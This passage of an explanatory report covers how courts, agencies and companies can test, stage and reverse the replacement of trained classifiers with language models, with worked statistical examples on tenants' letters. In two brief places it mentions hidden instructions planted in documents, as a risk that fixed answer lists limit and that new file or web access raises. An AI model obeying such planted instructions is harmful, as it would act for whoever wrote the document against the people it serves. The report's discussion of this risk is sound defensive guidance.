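The main safeguard for AI-written drafts is the judge, who must interpret, check and revise them and remains fully responsible for the decision. But a judge who checks one draft at a time, like a clinician who checks one note at a time, can't find out how often the tool fails. A court can learn that only by testing the tool, and the low-risk label removes the strongest reason to test it.

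Under the resolution, judges should preferably use tools that the court provides and monitors, but if the court offers none, they may subscribe to a chatbot personally as long as they follow the risk rules. Judges could then use a chatbot for some of a classifier's work without the court ever deciding to replace the classifier.

The resolution restricts the use of private or external language models in cases with sealed information, with exceptions, for example for anonymised documents. A court whose classifier sorts sealed files on its own computers therefore can't simply send the same files to a rented model. Itabira Online describes the rule more strictly, as a ban on using language models in such cases.

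### Should rules apply to the model or to its use?

These regimes reflect a wider disagreement over whether rules should depend on the type of tool or on how people use it. SR 26-2 excludes generative AI as a type of tool, while M-25-21 and most of the EU's high-risk rules apply based on use.

Supporters of use-based rules argue that the harm comes from the decision, however advanced the software is. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. In July, Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk uses of AI. Use-based rules also handle replacement better, because they still apply when the tool changes. If SR 26-2 covered every tool that screens messages for fraud, the bank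 in the earlier example would face the same expectations before and after the switch.

The case for rules about the model is that a general-purpose tool isn't supplied for a particular use, so someone has to notice and classify each new use, which nobody did at Veterans Affairs. Wang and colleagues also want regulators to distinguish general-purpose from task-specific AI, because tests of broad abilities are poor evidence of how well a model will do a particular job. When a supplier changes a model, the change may affect thousands of institutions at once, most of which can't examine the model themselves. The EU regulates suppliers of general-purpose models directly and requires them, among other things, to give information to companies that build on their models.

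How a model is used is the better basis for deciding when an institution must test a replacement. The housing agency knows how much harm a missed eviction letter does, and has labelled letters to test with. But it can't act on a change it doesn't know about, and Yu and colleagues found that a new version of a model can do much worse on the same task. A use-based rule would catch such a change only if it required retesting for each new version and suppliers also had to announce new versions.

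## How can an institution test and limit the replacement?

An institution can test a new tool even if its regulator does not require it. The best time to do so is while the old tool is still running, because both can then label the same documents.

### Define the task and the cost of mistakes

Suppose a second housing agency has a trained classifier that marks tenants' letters as urgent or routine, and is considering replacing it with a language model. The agency should first write down what the tool receives, which labels it may return, what staff do after each label and what each mistake costs. As in the earlier example, a missed eviction costs $2,000 and a false alarm costs $5. The agency should also decide in advance which results would make it keep the classifier, because people who have seen the scores can usually find a reason to accept them.

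The definitions also have to be in the prompt. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Regulatory Language Processor* (2026) describes how the department used a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to tag regulatory documents with details such as their sector and type. No central body had tagged them this way before, so the model didn't replace a classifier or existing staff work. The department compared the model's tags with those of two people, and an archivist judged all the tags on 604 documents. Both people got the document type right every time, while the model got it right 35% of the time.

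The prompt did not list the only three permitted types: guidance, standards and codes of conduct. When the department added the list, the model's score on a sample doubled to 70%, but it still got three documents in ten wrong on a field that people found manageable.

The department also reports that no two taggers differed significantly on any field. This can't be right for document type, where the people and the model were 65 points apart. The department's table of test results lists that difference as zero, so the calculation probably contains an error. An institution should check statistical conclusions against the raw counts.

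### Label a fresh sample

The agency needs recent letters, chosen at random, that nobody used to train the classifier or write the prompt. The people who label them shouldn't see either tool's answer first.

A language model is a poor substitute for these people. The Department for Business and Trade also had Llama check its own tags, and Llama marked 99% of its document types as correct, while the archivist marked 35% as correct. The department doesn't recommend replacing random human checks with this method.

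A random sample may contain too few of the most important cases. If 2% of letters are urgent, a sample of 1,000 will include about 20 urgent ones. A tool that finds 17 of them has a measured recall of 85%, but its true recall could be anywhere from 64% to 95%. The agency could add 200 letters from tenants who later had an eviction hearing, which would narrow the range to about 79–89%. It should report the added letters separately, because mixing them into the random sample would make urgent letters look far more common than they are.

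### Run both tools on the same letters

The agency runs both tools on its 1,000 random letters, with these invented results.

| | Language model right | Language model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Classifier wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%. To find out whether this could be luck, the agency can use McNemar's test, which counts only the letters where one tool was right and the other wrong. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls these "fixes" and "breaks". Here there are 70 fixes and 50 breaks. If the tools were equally good, each of these 120 letters would be like a coin toss, and the agency would expect about 60 of each. The test statistic is:

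(70 − 50)² / (70 + 50) = 3.33

The p-value is about 0.07, which means two equally accurate tools would produce a split at least this uneven in about 7% of such tests. By the usual 5% standard, the agency hasn't shown that the language model is more accurate.

A p-value above 5% doesn't show that the tools are equally accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which applied the same test to 400 cases, advises reading such a result as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than "no effect". The 5% threshold is also arbitrary. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives an example in which two language models differed by 0.46 points on about 10,000 questions, and one version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 while another gave 0.054.

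A range is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. The true gain in the agency's test probably lies between −0.1 and 4.1 points. If better accuracy is the agency's only reason to switch, it needs more evidence. If its supplier is about to withdraw the classifier, the agency mainly needs to know that the replacement isn't much worse overall, which this result suggests.

To estimate how many letters would settle the question, let d be the smallest gain that matters and s the share of letters on which exactly one tool is right. The formula in Kotawala then becomes:

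N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s − d²) / d²

With d = 0.02 and s = 0.12, the agency needs about 2,350 letters to have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point gain. If it tested each tool on separate letters instead, it would need about 3,200 for each. Kotawala warns that people who adapt the output of a common sample-size calculator to paired tests can end up with half the sample they need.

### Read the disagreements

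The language model gets 50 letters wrong that the classifier got right. If the agency receives 10,000 letters a month, about 500 tenants will get a wrong label that they wouldn't have got before, even if accuracy improves on average.

Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which letters it fixes and which it breaks. Suppose six of the 50 breaks are eviction letters that the new model misses, and only one of the 70 fixes is an eviction letter that the classifier missed. The other breaks and fixes involve false alarms.

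| | Missed evictions | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New mistakes | 6 | 44 | $12,220 |
| Old mistakes avoided | 1 | 69 | $2,345 |

The more accurate tool would cost the agency $9,875 more per 1,000 letters. Seven eviction letters are too few to be sure of this, so the extra 200 urgent letters are useful.

Someone should read all 120 disagreements, ideally without knowing which tool gave which label. Some will come from mistakes in the reference labels. Others will come from a term the prompt leaves undefined, or from a letter whose second page never reached the model. The 30 letters that both tools got wrong need the same review, because the category itself may be unclear.

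### Check subgroups

Suppose 100 of the letters are in Spanish, and that the classifier alone is right on 12 of them and the language model alone is right on three. Replacing the classifier then lowers accuracy on Spanish letters by nine points, while raising it by about three points on the other letters.

The formula above isn't reliable with so few disagreements. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact calculation when there are fewer than 25. Here, the exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.035, below the usual 5% threshold. But an agency that checks ten unrelated subgroups at that threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide 5% by the number of subgroups, but the Spanish result would then no longer be significant. Because the possible loss is large, the agency should label a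 few hundred more letters in Spanish before deciding.

### Repeat the runs and vary the prompt

The agency should run the language model several times on the same letters and count how many labels change. If 40 letters get different labels in identical runs, some of the 120 disagreements with the classifier are random variation in the model's output.

The institution should also try different prompts. In Emilia-Romagna, Palmieri gave GPT-4o the same 264 administrative acts with four prompting methods. The number of correct labels ranged from 145, when the model rated each act against one subject at a time, to 173, when it first made a shortlist. A single prompt with all the subjects produced 171. The region's project chose the single prompt because two more correct labels didn't justify twice as many requests.

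General advice about prompts cannot replace such a test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) found that well-intentioned additions to a prompt could improve one aspect of a model's output and worsen another.

When an agency tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best, that score tends to overstate the prompt's accuracy. If five prompts are all 90% accurate, the best of them will score, on average, up to about one percentage point higher by luck in a test of 1,000 letters. The agency should therefore choose its prompt on one set of letters and measure the final accuracy on another.

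### What a test without failures shows

Some mistakes are so serious that the agency wants none, such as marking a letter routine when the tenant has to leave within two days. Suppose it tests the language model on 300 such letters and the model gets every one right. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of such letters therefore has a 4.9% chance of passing this test.

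As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible failure rate after n trials without a failure is 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials. The trials also have to differ from each other, because 300 letters based on one charity's template would be closer to a single trial.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. The search of safety reports at Veterans Affairs was weak evidence because it was not a thorough search for harm.

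### The Colorado trial

All the tests above measure the tool alone. When staff edit or check its output, the institution also needs to know whether they work better with it. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Colorado's labour department, which decides unemployment benefit claims.

Officials called adjudicators often have to ask a claimant or a former employer for more information. Many keep their own lists of questions, which they copy and adapt for each case. The new tool used two small language models, both versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on past cases. One suggested topics, and the other drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator chose. The tool helped adjudicators draft questions and did not replace a classifier.

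Eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator used the tool one week and worked without it the next, with the starting condition chosen at random. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. Six members of the department's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing whether the adjudicators had used the tool.

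| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | – | 4 seconds shorter (p = 0.8) |
| Questions per follow-up | 3.8 | 4.3 (p = 0.002) |
| Claims with a follow-up | 87% | 87% |
| Reviewers' preference | – | No clear difference (p = 0.37) |

All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half believed it saved time. It sped up some cases that were already quick, but on complex ones, editing took up the time they had saved.

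The model would have looked much better in a comparison with past practice alone. Reviewers preferred its unedited drafts to the questions the department had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31%. Magesh and colleagues describe this difference as significant, but with only 90 comparisons the p-value was 0.1. More importantly, reviewers also preferred the questions adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. Without this control group, the department could have credited the model with an improvement that people made on their own.

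Magesh and colleagues offer several explanations. The eight adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, they had no backlog to clear, and they knew they were in a trial. Whether or not they used the model, they also worked from a new screen that put the relevant information in one place. If the screen explains much of the improvement, the department could get most of the benefit without a language model.

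The model may still help some staff. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers clearly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that it could help inexperienced staff during a surge in claims. This is plausible, but the result comes from only two people, who were grouped by their survey answers rather than by experience. The trial also didn't measure whether the model's questions led to more accurate decisions or fewer appeals.

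The trial is good evidence that this tool, with these adjudicators and no time pressure, offered little benefit on average. It is weaker evidence about current models, which are much more capable. The department required claims data to stay on systems it controlled, so it could choose only models that it could run there.

### Release in stages

The next step is to run the new tool on real work and record its answers without acting on them, while staff continue to follow the old tool. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends this for high-risk uses. The trial reveals problems that a prepared sample can miss, such as unreadable scans or a Monday-morning rush. The institution pays for both tools during the trial, and someone still has to label a sample of the results.

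Then the institution gives the new tool a small share of the work. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes how the operators of a large conversational assistant replaced its system. They first replayed requests on the new system without showing users the answers, then sent it a little traffic, and later expanded by region and language. They kept the previous system available throughout.

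The length of each stage should depend on how quickly mistakes come to light. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. At an agency that receives 10,000 letters a month, 10% of two days' post is about 67 letters, of which one or two are urgent. That is enough to find crashes and malformed answers but reveals almost nothing about missed evictions, which may take weeks to surface. During the trial, the agency could send a letter to a clerk if either the old tool or the new one marks it urgent, which would protect tenants but add some false alarms.

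The agency should also decide beforehand what would make it stop the replacement, including a lack of evidence. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) simulated a procedure in which the new model first handles 20% of cases and later all of them, while the old model keeps scoring in the background. If the correct labels arrive too late to check the first stage, the software returns to the old model and alerts staff. An institution that has stopped labelling should follow the same rule.

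To reverse the replacement, an institution has to restore more than the old model. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration, because a model depends on the software and data around it. For the housing agency, that includes the old threshold and text-extraction software. If the supplier has shut down the old classifier, the agency may have to return the work to clerks, so it needs enough of them who still know how to do it.

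### Fixed lists of answers

Software can force a language model to choose from a list by blocking every token that would lead to another answer. Suppose a model sorting letters for an agency gives "urgent" a probability of 0.30 and "routine" 0.20, with the other 0.50 spread over answers such as "It depends". Blocking those other answers raises "urgent" to 0.60 and "routine" to 0.40. The agency then no longer sees that the model had a 0.50 probability of giving neither label, so the list should include an option to send the letter to a person. A fixed list also limits what hidden instructions in a letter can achieve.

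Restricting the output doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that it can improve accuracy when the valid answers are known. Accuracy losses came from prompts that required the model to reason inside a rigid data format such as JSON. Letting the model reason freely and restricting only its final answer avoided most of these losses and added fewer than 15 tokens.

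Small models have more trouble with restricted output. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than three billion parameters can produce a wrong answer in a valid format, an error that ordinary software won't detect. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) found that small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long to solve maths problems with restricted output as with a plain prompt. The delay should be much smaller when the output is a label of one or two words rather than a worked solution.

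### A language model that returns scores

An institution can go further and remove the model's ability to generate text. Cash App's *Turning Large Language Models into Classifiers with Predictable Scaling* describes how the payments company did this for customer support. A language model's final layer normally has one output for every token in its vocabulary. Cash App turned the model into a narrow classifier by replacing that layer with one that has 640 outputs, one for each category in its labelled data.

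The company started with openly available Pythia models, trained them further on up to 30 billion tokens of support conversations, then fine-tuned them on a smaller labelled set. When a customer writes, the system shows a support worker the five highest-scoring prewritten replies, and the worker picks one and can edit it. The system can't generate new replies, but all five suggestions may be unsuitable.

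Cash App's case is one of the few that started with a trained classifier. The company reports that its new models were about 10% better than its earlier BERT classifier at including the right reply among the top five. Over a year, the suggestions saved workers an average of 7.38 seconds per case, or 3.56% of the total time, compared with choosing replies by hand. That comparison doesn't show how much time the new system saved over BERT.

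This approach is less flexible, because every new category needs new labels and training. Larger models were more accurate but slower, so Cash App prefers the smallest, with 410 million parameters, to avoid keeping workers waiting.

### A fixed version

An institution that stays on the version it tested misses later improvements. It can run an open-weight model itself so that a supplier can't withdraw it, but then it needs hardware and staff to maintain the model, and it may have to use a weaker one, as in Colorado.

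### A classifier for routine cases

Many institutions could keep their classifier and pass only uncertain cases to a language model. Suppose the classifier is 97% accurate on the 80% of letters where it is confident and 62% accurate on the rest. Alone, it is 90% accurate. If the language model gets 75% of the uncertain letters right, overall accuracy becomes:

0.80 × 97% + 0.20 × 75% = 92.6%

The agency pays for the language model on only a fifth of its letters. But if the model got only 60% of the uncertain letters right, the combination would be slightly less accurate than the classifier alone.

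The arrangement therefore works only if the low-scoring cases are harder and the second model is better at them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested this on grading students' work, using a small and a large model from each of three suppliers. Claude's small model passed 7% of decisions to the large one, and the pair came close to the large model's accuracy. GPT's small model passed on 47%, which saved much less. Gemini's pair cut costs by 81% but was less accurate than the large model alone.

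*When to Call an LLM* (2026) reports that a cheap classifier that passes some cases to a language model did best on every dataset the study used for recognising emotions in conversations. That result is probably a little optimistic, because the study used the test labels to choose the threshold for passing on a case. An institution has to choose the threshold using whatever labels it has. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) found that an earlier method for setting the threshold from such labels often missed its accuracy target, because users usually work with small samples.

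A combined system also leaves the classifier's confident mistakes in place. In the example above, the classifier makes 24 of these mistakes in every 1,000 letters, and the language model never receives those letters. The agency can find the mistakes only by checking some of the confident cases too.

OpenAI's content moderation has a similar gap, because its language model assesses only the content that small classifiers select. If the classifiers select 90% of harmful posts and the language model recognises 90% of those, the system finds only 81%. OpenAI recommends a model that reads written rules where those rules change quickly, examples are scarce and some delay is acceptable. Elsewhere, a trained classifier may be enough.

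### A language model as a labeller

An institution can also use a language model temporarily, to label training data for a small classifier, as Softplan and Emilia-Romagna did. The classifier costs little to run, and the language model's supplier can't withdraw it.

A classifier trained on a language model's labels may magnify the model's weaknesses. On social policy, one of the 19 subjects in Emilia-Romagna, GPT-4o had an F1 of 40%. The better of the two classifiers trained on its output scored zero, although 50 of the training acts carried that label. In a second project, on Bulgarian family law, Palmieri found that Gemini never assigned the category for personal relations between spouses, though six of the 123 test judgments belonged there. A classifier couldn't learn that category if Gemini also never assigned it to the training documents. People should therefore label extra examples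 of rare categories, and they still have to label the test set.

### When to test again

Any of these changes can make earlier results out of date.

| Change | What the institution should check again |
|---|---|
| New model version, supplier or settings | All scores, including how often labels change between runs |
| Edited prompt, definition or list of answers | Every category, not only the one the edit was meant to improve |
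| New scanner, text-extraction software or length limit | Documents whose text now reaches the tool differently |
| Documents sent in batches instead of singly | All scores |
| New law, form, language or region | Reference labels and scores for the cases affected |
| A category becomes much more or less common | Precision and thresholds |
| Retrained classifier or moved threshold in a combined system | Which cases reach the language model, and overall accuracy |
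| New use for the same labels | The cost of each mistake and whether the tool is still good enough |
| Fewer reviewers or less time per case | Errors that remain after review |
| New access to files, email or the web | Security, including hidden instructions |

A small edit to the prompt doesn't call for the full procedure. The agency can rerun its labelled letters in an afternoon and read the new disagreements. *AURA* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing faults in recommendation systems, describes keeping a numbered version of every prompt and comparing it with past results before upgrading a model.

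Some changes come without warning, so the agency also needs to test on a schedule. Each month it could run the language model on the same set of letters. If far more labels change than did in the original repeat runs, the tool has probably changed. This test won't reveal a change in the letters the agency receives, so people also have to label a fresh random sample from time to time. For a collection of 30,000 documents, the Department for Business and Trade would check about 400. At 92% accuracy, that sample gives a margin of error of just under three points, so the check would detect a serious decline but could easily miss a small one.
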